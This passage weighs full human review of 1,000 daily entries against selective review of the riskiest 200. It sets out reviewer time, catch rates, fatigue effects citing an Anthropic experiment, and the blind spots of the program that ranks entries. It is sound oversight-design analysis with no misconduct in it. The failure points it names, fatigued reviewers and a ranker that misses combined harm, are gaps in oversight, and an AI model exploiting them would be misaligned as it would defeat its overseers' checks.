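Reviewing the remaining 800 entries takes another 6.7 hours, stops about 3 more bad entries and loses about 40 more good ones. If a good entry is worth 1 point, this is worthwhile only if a bad entry does more than about 12 points of harm, even before paying the reviewer. Reviewing the riskiest 200 is worthwhile if a bad entry does more than about 0.7 points of harm. Full review therefore makes sense only where errors are very harmful, as with procedures that can send payments.

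The comparison also assumes that the reviewer is as alert at the thousandth entry as at the first. If reading all 1,000 lowers her catch rate to 40%, full review lets in 12 bad entries, more than the 7 that get in when she reads 200 attentively. If her catch rate over the full day is below 64%, the company pays for five times as much reading and still lets in more bad entries. In Anthropic's experiment, the catch rate fell by about 70% within a single session, far more than the drop from 80% to 64% that would make the two approaches equal here. That experiment used a different task and began from a much lower rate, so a company would have to measure its own reviewers.

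The weak point of selective review is the program that ranks the entries. If it did no better than chance, the 200 entries reviewed would include only 4 of the day's 20 bad ones, and the reviewer would stop about 3 of them. A program that scores entries individually would also miss harm that appears only when entries are read together.

Thirty seconds is probably too little time for the entries that matter most. The reviewer can read the £180 note in two seconds, but she has to open the conversation to find out about the trade fair. If that takes two minutes per entry, reviewing all 1,000 would take 33 hours a day, the work of more than four people. Reviewing 200 would take 6.7 hours, which one person could do if she can stay attentive for that long.
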